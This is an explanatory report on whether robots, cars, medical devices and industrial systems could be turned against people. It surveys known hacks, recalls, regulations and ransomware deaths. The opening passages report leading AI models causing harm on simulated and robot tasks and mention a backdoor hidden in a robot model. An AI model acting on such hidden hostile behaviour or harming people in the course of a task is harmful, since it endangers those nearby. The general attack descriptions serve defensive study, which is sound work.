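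*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) found generally high rates of harm across six leading models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 with physical robots. Huang then added a separate decision model that reviews the task at the start, then each action, and finally any irreversible step. This reduced harm with all six models and slowed them only a little.

For now, the most skilled models run on the servers of companies that can monitor requests and close accounts. An attacker could avoid this supervision by running an open model privately, but the open model tested in RoboHarm performed poorly. RoboHarm tested only one open model and one type of robot arm, and open models have been catching up with the leading ones in most other areas.

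### The case for starting safety work early

The Physical AI Safety Institute wants researchers to work on these problems before capable robots are common. Its white paper concerns robot foundation models, which are large AI models that turn plain instructions such as "tidy the kitchen" into physical movements. The institute argues that an AI system must at present persuade a person to carry out a harmful act in the world, and that a good enough robot would remove that obstacle. Developers also have strong reasons to run these models on the robot itself, because doing so avoids delays and lost connections, but a model there is harder to protect from tampering than one on a company's server.

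The institute counts $18.7 billion raised by companies building such models and robots, and says that, as far as it knows, almost no funding is dedicated to their safety. This comparison excludes anything the companies themselves spend on safety. It also excludes decades of research on preventing collisions, which the institute acknowledges but considers too narrow.

Others make similar arguments. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists robotics among the neglected areas of AI safety and points out that today's AI systems still depend on people for physical work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab called Convergent Robotics, stress that physical harm is often irreversible and that shutting down a fleet could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes one by one. All three organisations have an interest in the field growing, since the institute is asking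 for donations, the lab is looking for collaborators and the funder is inviting applications.

These groups concede much of the objection that present robots are too unreliable to be dangerous in the ways the groups describe. The institute reports that robot foundation models typically succeed 80% to 90% of the time in controlled benchmarks, expects them to do worse elsewhere, and accepts that it would now be easier for an AI system to use people than robots. Alt and colleagues note that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at object-handling tasks they were not trained on. The institute answers that companies will have to fix frequent failures before they can sell many robots, so it is concerned about later robots that pass their tests and then do unexpected harm.

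Whether that answer justifies urgency depends on how soon robots become dexterous, and forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But in Project Fetch, a task that had ended in failure became a ten-minute job in less than a year, though Anthropic made no special effort to improve its models at robotics. Coefficient Giving cites Epoch AI research that found that the largest models for robotic handling use only about 1% of the computing power of leading AI models, and that the main shortage appears to be training data. Putting more robots to work would supply more data.

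A robot too unreliable for customers could also be useful to an attacker, who may need it to work only once. Suppose a plan has six steps, like the one for cutting the apple, and each step independently works 80% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. That rate is too low for a kitchen robot, but an attacker who could try five times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances against most people, who will leave or switch off the robot after seeing one failed attempt. It is more accurate for people who cannot leave, such as a patient in bed.

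The argument for early work is therefore reasonable as preparation, but weaker as a response to what attackers can do now. Darknavy's humanoid did not need a better AI model to reach the reporter, and training such models better would not have stopped it. The institute's research topics do include the security of robot fleets, which would help against both current and future hijackers. Its proposals for studying the inner workings of robot models will be more useful against attacks like Binghamton's, where the hostile behaviour is hidden in the model and the rest of the software is unaltered.

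## Could cars be turned against people?

Unlike most robots, cars are powerful enough to hurt people and operate close to them. The danger therefore depends on the other three conditions: whether an outsider can get write access, whether they can aim the car, and which safeguards still work.

For a pedestrian, the outcome depends mostly on speed. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated the risk from US crashes in the 1990s in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011):

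| Speed at impact | Average risk of death |
|---|---|
| 23 mph | 10% |
| 32 mph | 25% |
| 42 mph | 50% |
| 50 mph | 75% |
| 58 mph | 90% |

The insurers' institute found a somewhat lower risk at 35 mph (19%) in a smaller and more recent set of crashes. The risk also rises with age, and Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph has about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The risk climbs so steeply between 30 and 50 mph that a safeguard could save many lives just by slowing a hijacked car.

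### Between the mobile network and the brakes

A modern car can have dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, each controlling something like the brakes, the steering or the windows. They exchange messages over an internal network, usually a CAN (controller area network). On a classic CAN line, every unit receives every message, and the standard has no built-in way to check which unit sent it. A brake unit will therefore tend to act on any correctly formed command, whichever computer it came from.

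Someone attacking from a distance would normally have to get through several layers:

1. The connected unit, which has its own mobile connection and handles app commands, emergency calls and over-the-air updates. The touchscreen system is often part of it or closely linked to it.
2. A gateway, which decides which messages may pass from the connected side of the car to the driving side.
3. The control units for the engine, brakes and steering, which have checks of their own. Many ignore maintenance commands while the car is moving, for example.
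4. Whatever the driver can still do by hand or foot. In most cars, fluid in a pipe carries the push of the brake pedal to the wheels, and a shaft joins the steering wheel to the front axle.

The gateway can't block everything. In *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026), Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian company that tests cars, says that makers cannot completely separate the screen from the controls, because functions such as parking assistance need both. How much of a car an intruder can reach from the screen depends on how well that model limits the connection.

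CAN XL, a newer version of the network, may not solve the problem. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in CAN XL, which the researchers expect to become the main network for driver assistance. Someone who controlled one computer on the network could replace another computer's messages or knock that computer offline. The researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial hardware in a laboratory, and one manufacturer has released a fix. An attacker would still need another way into the car, and few cars on the road use CAN XL yet. The researchers want the standard corrected now because carmakers will otherwise build the flaws into hardware that lasts more than a decade.

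### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

Researchers had been sending false messages onto cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would first have to get close to the car. Charlie Miller and IOActive's Chris Valasek answered that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), which describes how they gained physical control of some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee from a distance.

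Miller and Valasek got into the Jeep through its touchscreen system. According to CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, some of these systems accepted connections from the mobile network of Sprint, an American carrier, so an attacker needed only access to that network. With a reporter from Wired at the wheel, Miller and Valasek cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes. Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

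The safeguards in the control units partly worked. Miller and Valasek could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only in reverse. In 2016 they got past some of these limits and turned the wheel at higher speeds, but they did it with a laptop plugged into the car.

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the flaw researchers used to take over a Jeep remotely, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). Sprint blocked the attack's route through its network, which protected cars even if their owners did nothing, and Chrysler mailed owners USB sticks with new software. The researchers took over only cars they had permission to use.

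A year later, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent applied the brakes of a moving Tesla from 12 miles away. Tesla sent out a fix over the air within about ten days. Attackers could abuse over-the-air updates, but carmakers can also use them to fix flaws much faster than by post.

### Steering a moving car over the internet

In 2025 PCAutomotive, now called PCA Cyber Security, remotely took control of the steering in a moving car, a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Miller and Valasek had not managed to do this remotely. According to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025), the researchers got in through the touchscreen system's Bluetooth connection and then set up a lasting connection over the mobile network. An attacker would have to be near the car only once and could be anywhere after that.

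*Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes the demonstration, in which one researcher sat at a laptop while two others rode in the car. He tracked the car, recorded their conversation and played it back to them through the speakers. He then sounded the horn, folded the mirrors and yanked the steering wheel. The attack did not give him control of the accelerator or brakes, according to *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (Centro, 2025), so the people inside could presumably still have stopped the car.

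PCAutomotive told Nissan about its findings in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them the following January. Nissan declined to tell SecurityWeek what it had done about them, so owners cannot easily find out whether their cars are safe. The demonstration is still the clearest evidence that a stranger could endanger the people in an ordinary car. Such an attack is a capability threat to the occupants of a vulnerable Leaf, because a sudden pull on the wheel at motorway speed could cause a crash before the driver reacts.

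A security audit later that year found a way into far more cars. *Grand theft telematics* (2025), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes how the company's researchers worked entirely remotely, starting from a contractor's public website. They eventually gained full control of the servers that communicate with all of an unnamed manufacturer's connected cars. They could also replace the firmware of a car's connected unit, and from there they reached the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says attackers could have forced a gear change or turned off the engine while the car was moving.

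If that is right, the attacker did not need physical access to the car or a mistake by its owner. But Kaspersky does not describe trying these commands on a moving car, does not claim to have controlled the steering, and does not say whether the manufacturer has fixed the flaws. It advises the manufacturer, among other things, to make connected units check that commands are genuine. The main danger from a stopped engine is a collision from behind, as with the faulty Wrangler update of 2025, because the driver can usually still steer and brake.

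The most publicized case of 2026 is weaker evidence. In September the Australian television programme Four Corners showed the security company Fortify Labs interfering with a Chinese pickup, the BYD Shark 6. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the aim was to simulate the access a manufacturer already has, rather than to find a way in. The researchers needed physical access to install software on the touchscreen unit, and could then control that software remotely. To turn off the lights and start the wipers, they also connected a small computer to the car's internal wiring, where it imitated a hijacked control unit.

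BYD objected that the hacker had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fortify Labs does not dispute this. It also says the car's internal separation kept the researchers out of more sensitive parts, such as the cameras, though they did not try to break through it. Zurvas's *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (2026) reported on 1 October that BYD Australia had confirmed an over-the-air fix for the touchscreen flaw was coming. Zurvas called the Four Corners programme biased for looking only at Chinese cars, and Fortify Labs says the same risks apply to manufacturers everywhere.

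### Unlocking, starting and stopping

Most headlines about hacked cars concern access to locks, engines and owners' accounts. These attacks can reach many cars but give attackers little or no control over how a car drives. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, July 2026) reports a flaw in models from brands including Honda, Toyota and Jeep. The flaw might be very useful to a thief or stalker.

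*Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more serious weakness that Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found at two car brands. The brands' login servers still accepted the default password for an administrator's page. The researchers took over a test account, located the car, then unlocked and started it with the owner present. They say they could have done the same with any customer account on those servers. Both companies fixed the problem about two hours after the researchers told them.

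In July, Shah found another way into one of the brands' Australian systems that could start with just a number plate, and he has not said whether the company has fixed the flaw. An attacker could use a plate to choose a victim. The flaw is a physical danger because a violent person could use it to find someone's car and get in, but they would then have to hurt the victim in person. Starting an engine from an app does not normally put the car in gear.

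According to the University of Gothenburg's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, weaknesses have moved from cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to the cars. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third of flaws were found outside the car. A flaw in an app or cloud service may expose every customer at once, but it usually gives an attacker only the commands the app already offers.

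Preventing cars from starting is easier than crashing them, and it has already happened. In January 2026 hackers attacked Delta, a Russian company that makes car alarms. Some owners could not unlock or start their cars with the company's app, McManus reports. The attack mainly caused inconvenience, but it could do more harm to someone who needs to get to hospital or escape a fire. Stopping a moving car is more dangerous, and the occupants may have no warning.

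### What Yutong could do to Oslo's buses

The manufacturer has the easiest access to a vehicle. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined this in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong of China and the other a three-year-old bus from VDL of the Netherlands. Ruter looked at both surveillance and control, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). It found no risk of the cameras sending pictures out, because they had no internet connection.

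The important difference between the buses was how they received updates. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so a technician had to connect to it to install updates. Yutong could access its bus remotely for updates and diagnostics. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reports that this access could in theory let Yutong stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that the connection reached the battery and power management systems, which the maker needs to access for maintenance.

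Some reports described this as remote control, but Fortune (2025) said more exactly that Yutong could turn the buses off. The risks Ruter described did not include steering or accelerating a bus from China. Stopping a bus in a tunnel or on a railway crossing could still hurt people, but the more likely result is a stranded bus, or a city without much of its bus service. Ruter operates around 300 Yutong buses, according to the newspaper Aftenposten, cited in Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*.

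Yutong rejects the claim. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's position that updates happen only with the operator's explicit approval and affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Ruter asked what the connection made possible, while Yutong described how it uses the connection. Requiring approval is a good safeguard against careless updates, but it is less useful if the company ignores the rule, or if an intruder gains control of the company's systems and only software enforces the approval step.

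### Parked cars are no longer blind

Munroe's assumption that parked cars can't detect their surroundings was reasonable in 2012. Since then, twenty carmakers have fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new passenger cars in the United States. These cars have a camera, a radar or both, and software that can apply the brakes without the driver. Many can also steer to stay in their lane.

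Some cars can move with nobody inside. Tesla's Summon feature lets an owner call a car across a car park from a phone, and other makers sell cars that can edge in and out of a tight space by themselves. The software in such a car can start it, select a gear, steer and brake. Makers limit these features to low speeds and short distances, but largely through software. Older cars will remain common for a long time, since the average American car was nearly 13 years old in 2025.

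Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are the most automated cars. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 3,000 at the start of 2026. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China had roughly 1,000 each. All four companies planned to expand, so the total is now probably well above 6,000. A robotaxi constantly tracks the people around it, and hostile software could use that tracking to aim the car at them. A passenger in the back seat could not easily reach the controls, and Amazon's Zoox robotaxis have no steering wheel.

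Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can rewrite a robotaxi's driving software, let alone make the car pursue someone. An attacker might more easily confuse or halt the cars, which could leave many of them blocking streets. A car that searches for victims by itself remains a hypothetical threat for now. Robotaxis can already detect people, but an attacker would also need a way to change their software.

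A human attacker could also use a parked car with cameras. If the attacker can see the video and send driving commands quickly enough, they can steer around the trees and telephone poles that Munroe expected to stop the car. Each car would need its own operator, as a hijacked robot would.

### The steering wheel as a safeguard

Munroe also counted on the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels. Most cars still have that link, but an electric motor now usually helps to turn it. The motor can turn the steering wheel too, which is why the Leaf's steering wheel could move in the driver's hands. A driver who holds on firmly may be able to overpower the motor. Makers normally limit how hard assistance systems can pull, but they often set that limit in software.

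A car with steer-by-wire has no shaft connecting the steering wheel to the road wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a computer controls motors at the axle, so the driver cannot overpower the motors by hand. Tesla's Cybertruck, the NIO ET9 and some versions of the Lexus RZ work this way. A recall in October 2025 covered about 63,600 Cybertrucks, nearly all of those built by then, or around one in 4,500 American cars. Manufacturers add spare motors, sensors and power supplies in case one fails, but these would not help if the steering computers all ran the same hostile software.

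Munroe could pull a parking brake lever attached to a cable, but most new cars have a switch that signals a computer to apply the brake. Holding the switch usually brings a moving car to an emergency stop. This works well if the driver faints but is less reliable if an attacker controls the computer that reads the switch. The ordinary brake pedal is still the better defence in most cars because it can push fluid to the brakes even when the power assistance fails. However, the antilock system's software controls valves that can release that pressure.

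### How many cars could an attacker reach?

Munroe estimated that about ten million cars were moving in the United States at any moment. Americans now drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 mph, and with 8,760 hours in a year, the calculation is:

3,300,000,000,000 ÷ 30 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 12.6 million cars

If vehicles average 35 mph, 10.8 million are being driven at any given time on average, with more at rush hour and far fewer at night. That is only about 4% of the roughly 290 million vehicles in the country, so an attacker who could make parked cars drive away would have many more to choose from.

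Nobody could take over all 12.6 million cars through one flaw, because different companies made them and they run different software. The shares in this table are invented to show how each condition reduces the total. Each share is a fraction of the row above it.

| Cars that meet the condition | Illustrative share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on American roads | – | 12.6 million |
| Made by the company whose systems the attacker has entered | 10% | 1.26 million |
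| Online and running the vulnerable software | 30% | about 380,000 |
| Able to take steering, braking or engine commands through it at road speed | 10% | about 38,000 |
| Driver cannot regain control in time | 20% | about 7,600 |

The result depends heavily on the middle rows. Kaspersky's finding covered all of one manufacturer's connected cars. If 80% of the moving cars in the second row were online and vulnerable, and all of those accepted driving commands, about a million would remain before accounting for drivers' reactions. If the gateway in every model blocked such commands, the number would be zero. Researchers have published good evidence about particular models, but nobody outside the industry can say what share of cars would accept dangerous commands at speed.

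The table is also of little use for assessing an attack on one person. The attacker needs only one vulnerable car, but the victim has to be in it or in front of it.

### What the rules require

Two United Nations regulations, adopted in 2020, set the main international requirements. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to show that it has a system for finding and managing risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and that it has applied the system to the model it wants to sell. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering, record which software each model has, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe.

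In the European Union, both have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not comply. But the rules mostly cover how a company manages risk, and they do not guarantee that a particular car will withstand a skilled attacker. Cars already on the road when the rules took effect, such as the 2020 Leaf, did not have to meet them.

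The United States has no equivalent approval system, and its road safety regulator's guidance on cybersecurity is voluntary. The Commerce Department issued a connected-vehicle rule in January 2025 that restricts who can supply the technology. From model year 2027, it bans connection and automated driving software with close ties to China or Russia, and it bars manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The ban on connection hardware with such ties starts with model year 2030.

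This rule would reduce the risk of a foreign government ordering a company to misuse its access. It would not have prevented the Jeep attack, which relied on a flaw in an American brand's cars. As issued, it excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover city buses like those in Oslo.

### Has anyone crashed a car this way?

There is no public record of anyone deliberately causing a crash by hacking a car remotely. Pentz told McManus in December 2026 that most of the vulnerabilities still appear only in research. He suggested that criminals either lack the technology or see too little profit in it. The second explanation is plausible, because thieves already make money from simpler electronic attacks. Thieves stole security researcher Ian Tabor's car after reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight.

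Profit could eventually motivate attacks on cars. Fortify Labs is worried about ransomware, in which criminals disable a system and demand payment to restore it. A manufacturer with a million immobilised cars would be under great pressure to pay. McManus cites a survey in which 83% of automotive software developers thought vehicles would likely be significant targets for hackers within three years. The survey reflects informed opinion about attacks in general, and such attacks could make money without hurting anybody.

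The lack of recorded crashes caused by hacking is fairly good evidence against frequent attacks, since the Jeep demonstration showed over a decade ago what to look for. It is weaker evidence that no attack has ever happened, because crash recorders can store a car's speed, braking and steering from the seconds before an impact but do not normally show whether an unexpected command came from the car's own software or from an intruder imitating it. Investigators could therefore mistake a single attack for driver error, though they would be much less likely to miss an attack that made hundreds of cars of the same make swerve on the same afternoon.

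## Could medical devices, utilities or industrial plants be made to harm people?

An insulin pump's tube runs under the patient's skin, so while the patient wears it, the pump meets three of the five conditions for direct harm: the drug is strong enough to cause harm, a person is within reach, and nobody has to aim. A waterworks or power station reaches far more people through pipes and wires, but there is usually a delay, as well as other equipment that may catch a fault before it harms anyone.

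Hostile software could make these systems hurt people by taking a wrong action, such as giving an overdose, or by stopping a service people need. If a robot arm moves dangerously, cutting its power is nearly always the right response. Cutting the power to a ventilator protects the patient from a wrong setting but also stops their air, so an emergency stop is much less useful when people depend on the machine.

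### Insulin pumps and pacemakers

In June 2019, Medtronic recalled several older insulin pumps. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that a stranger near the patient could connect to a pump wirelessly and change its settings. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, while too little lets acids build up in the blood. In 2011, the security researcher Barnaby Jack had made a Medtronic pump empty its reservoir on stage.

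The American Hospital Association's *Certain Medtronic insulin pumps recalled due to cybersecurity risk* (2019) reports that Medtronic could not fix the recalled models with new software, so it offered other pumps to the estimated 4,000 Americans using them. The FDA told patients to pay attention to alarms and immediately cancel any unintended dose until the replacements arrived. This is a reasonable safeguard while patients are awake, but they might not notice a dose in time to cancel it if they are asleep.

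A 2017 recall of Abbott pacemakers affected many more people. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes flaws that let a highly skilled attacker near the patient send commands to the pacemaker or run down its battery. Researchers had demonstrated the attack publicly but had not released the code. Abbott wrote new firmware, which a clinician could install in about three minutes without surgery. The American Hospital Association's *Abbott updating pacemaker firmware to correct cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that the recall affected 465,000 devices in the United States, with no known harm to patients.

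The update carried its own risk. The FDA's notice at the time said that 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely after the company's earlier firmware updates. At that rate, updating every American patient would disable about 14 pacemakers:

465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14

No attacks on pacemakers were known, so it was not clear that every patient should get the update. Abbott's medical advisers left the decision to doctors and patients. They suggested that patients who could not manage without pacing get the update where a temporary pacemaker and a replacement were ready.

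Researchers are still finding similar weaknesses. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) describes work by Marie Moe, a security researcher who has a pacemaker, and two colleagues. They found that the Biotronik Evia DR-T did not check who was changing its settings or firmware, and they demonstrated some attacks from close range.

An attacker could use an unpatched device of this kind to harm the person who depends on it. But the attacker must be within radio range of each patient, so these devices pose more of a threat to individuals than to large groups.

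### The Contec patient monitors

The main warning of 2025 concerned the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure but does not act on the patient. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) explains that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to what it displays. A false reading could hide an emergency or prompt a nurse to give an unneeded drug.

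Attackers could also reach these patient monitors from much farther away than they could reach a pacemaker. In January 2025, the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* warned that an outsider might control them remotely and could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a network at once. The FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths. It advised staff to check that the screen matches the patient's condition, which is easier at the bedside than at a central desk.

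The company's patch, announced that July, removes all networking from the monitors. This prevents remote attacks, but staff then have to be in the room to read a monitor.

The security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor". The monitors sent data to a fixed internet address, and Claroty noted that the operator's manual gave that address as the one hospitals should use for their central system. According to SecurityWeek, Claroty considered this an insecure design with no sign of malicious intent. If Claroty is right, there is less reason to suspect the manufacturer, but an intruder could exploit the monitors just as easily.

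### Stricter rules for new devices

Since 29 March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a connected medical device to show how they will keep it secure. They must submit a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after the device goes on sale, processes for keeping it secure and supplying updates, and a list of its software components, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to refuse to consider an application that does not meet these requirements, according to JD Supra's *FDA issues implementation guidance*.

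The FDA's detailed advice on meeting these requirements is now in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced the June 2025 version. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* attributes the revision to new rules on manufacturers' quality systems, so the agency's approach to security does not seem to have changed.

The law does not cover devices whose applications were submitted before the March 2023 cutoff, unless the manufacturer later changes the device enough to need a new review. Hospitals often keep equipment for ten years or more, so many of their devices will predate the rules well into the 2030s.

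### Has a hijacked device hurt a patient?

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone injuring a patient by hijacking a medical device. This is reasonable evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that none has happened. For example, low blood sugar is common among people who take insulin, so a doctor may have no reason to suspect that someone tampered with a patient's insulin pump.

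In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the battery of the connected insulin pump and made it shut down earlier than users expected. The FDA's recall notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. The harm was accidental, but it shows that bad software distributed to phones can injure many patients by stopping their treatment.

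Attackers have also broken into device makers. SC Media's *Medtronic warns patients of data exposure following April cyberattack* (2026) reports that intruders had access to Medtronic's corporate network for nearly a week in April 2026. The company says the attack exposed personal and health information but did not affect its devices or patient care. Posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, counts at least ten medical technology companies attacked by early September. The effects included computer failures, leaked data and disrupted treatment.

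### Two deaths during attacks on hospitals

Attacks on hospitals' ordinary computers have done more harm than attacks on medical devices. Investigators reached different conclusions about two deaths that have received particular attention.

In September 2020 ransomware disabled the servers of Düsseldorf University Hospital. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman had to go to neighbouring Wuppertal, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. The attackers had apparently hit the hospital by mistake. When the police told them, they handed over a digital key to unlock the servers, according to TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. The hospital did not take emergency patients again until 23 September.

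In 2020, newspapers reported a woman's death in Germany as the first known death from a cyberattack, and prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide investigation. They closed it that November because they could not establish that the ransomware attack caused her death. Fortune's *Ransomware did not lead to a woman's death in Germany* (2020) credits the journalist William Ralston with correcting the story.

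Investigators looking into a woman's death after a ransomware attack on a Dusseldorf hospital consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute. Schneier (2020), in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, quotes the prosecutor Markus Hartmann's conclusion that the woman was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at any hospital. Proof that the delay had shortened her life by even a few hours could have been enough to establish legal causation, but the evidence did not show this.

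The second death followed an attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals in London. A criminal group called Qilin encrypted the company's files, which slowed blood tests for hospitals. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* (2024) lists affected hospitals, mental health services, district nurses and family doctors across south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025).

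A King's College Hospital patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital trust reviewed the patient's care and found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS* (2025) reports that the trust kept the other factors confidential. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

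The two investigations applied different tests. A prosecutor has to prove that the patient would have lived longer without the attack. A patient safety review looks for anything that contributed to the death, whether or not it was decisive, so that the hospital can prevent it from happening again. The London finding might therefore not support a homicide charge. But the different tests probably do not fully explain the different conclusions, since Hartmann thought the delay in Düsseldorf had no effect on the outcome.

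### Deaths that only statistics can show

If an attack hastens patients' deaths, most of those patients would be hard to identify individually because they were already ill. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for them in the records of Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The working paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

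The researchers compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area. They excluded near neighbours because those take in the patients whom the attacked hospital turns away. The basic calculation is:

effect = change at attacked hospitals − change at comparison hospitals

If, for example, deaths rise from 3 to 4 per 100 patients at attacked hospitals and stay at 3 at comparison hospitals, the estimated effect is one extra death per 100 patients. If a bad week for flu had raised deaths at the comparison hospitals to 3.5 per 100, the estimate would fall to 0.5.

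An attack also changes which patients arrive, because ambulances go elsewhere, so the most useful result is for patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Their death rate rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). SecureWorld (2024), using the researchers' earlier results, reports that deaths rose from about three per 100 patients to four. The researchers once estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

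This method cannot identify which patients would have lived, and its results would be misleading if something else went wrong at the attacked hospitals in the same weeks. The researchers found no sign of other problems in the weeks before the attacks. The effect was also greatest in the most severe attacks, as expected if the attacks were the cause. The study is the best evidence that cyberattacks already kill people in some numbers by stopping services, without an intruder having to take control of a pump or a ventilator.

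### Attacks on plants and power grids

Attackers have damaged industrial equipment and cut off electricity, but there is no public record of anyone dying as a direct result. These are the best-known cases:

| Attack | Physical effect | Sign of the effort involved | Known deaths or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Probably destroyed about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Several previously unknown Windows flaws, and code for one particular plant | None |
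| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Serious damage after a blast furnace failed to shut down properly | Detailed knowledge of industrial controls | None |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Months of preparation in three companies' networks | None |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Malicious software written for grid equipment | None |
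| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down | Malicious software written for one make of safety controller | None |

The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. It spread to around 100,000 computers, but it checked for a specific arrangement of equipment and did almost nothing where that was missing. Its programmers used stolen certificates to make parts of it look genuine, and signed updates are vulnerable to the same method. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

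Much less is known about the steel mill. Nearly everything comes from a short passage in the German information security agency's annual report, which did not name the plant. The agency said the intruders first got into the office network and from there reached the production systems. It did not say whether they damaged the furnace deliberately.

In the first Ukrainian attack, intruders used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Staff drove out and closed the breakers by hand. The second attack was shorter but may have been more ambitious. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable devices that protect the grid, so that restoring the power would damage equipment.

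Triton is the most worrying for human safety because the attackers targeted the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Without that protection, a later fault or a second attack could have caused an explosion or a toxic leak. An apparent mistake in the attackers' software made the controllers shut the plant down. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

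The absence of deaths is therefore only partly reassuring. In Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, people seem to have escaped worse harm because the attackers made mistakes. Commands alone can wreck heavy machinery, as engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed in a 2007 test by destroying a 27-tonne diesel generator.

### Why an attacker needs to know the plant

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, motors and valves. Each plant programs its PLCs for its own equipment, so the same output might open a drain in one factory and turn on a lamp in another. An intruder with write access to a PLC may therefore not know what each output does.

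To cause a disaster, an attacker has to know what each switch does, how the process responds, which alarms will sound, and whether a relief valve or another mechanical device will limit the damage. The operators also have to be slow to notice. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they would have needed a copy of the target equipment to test it on.

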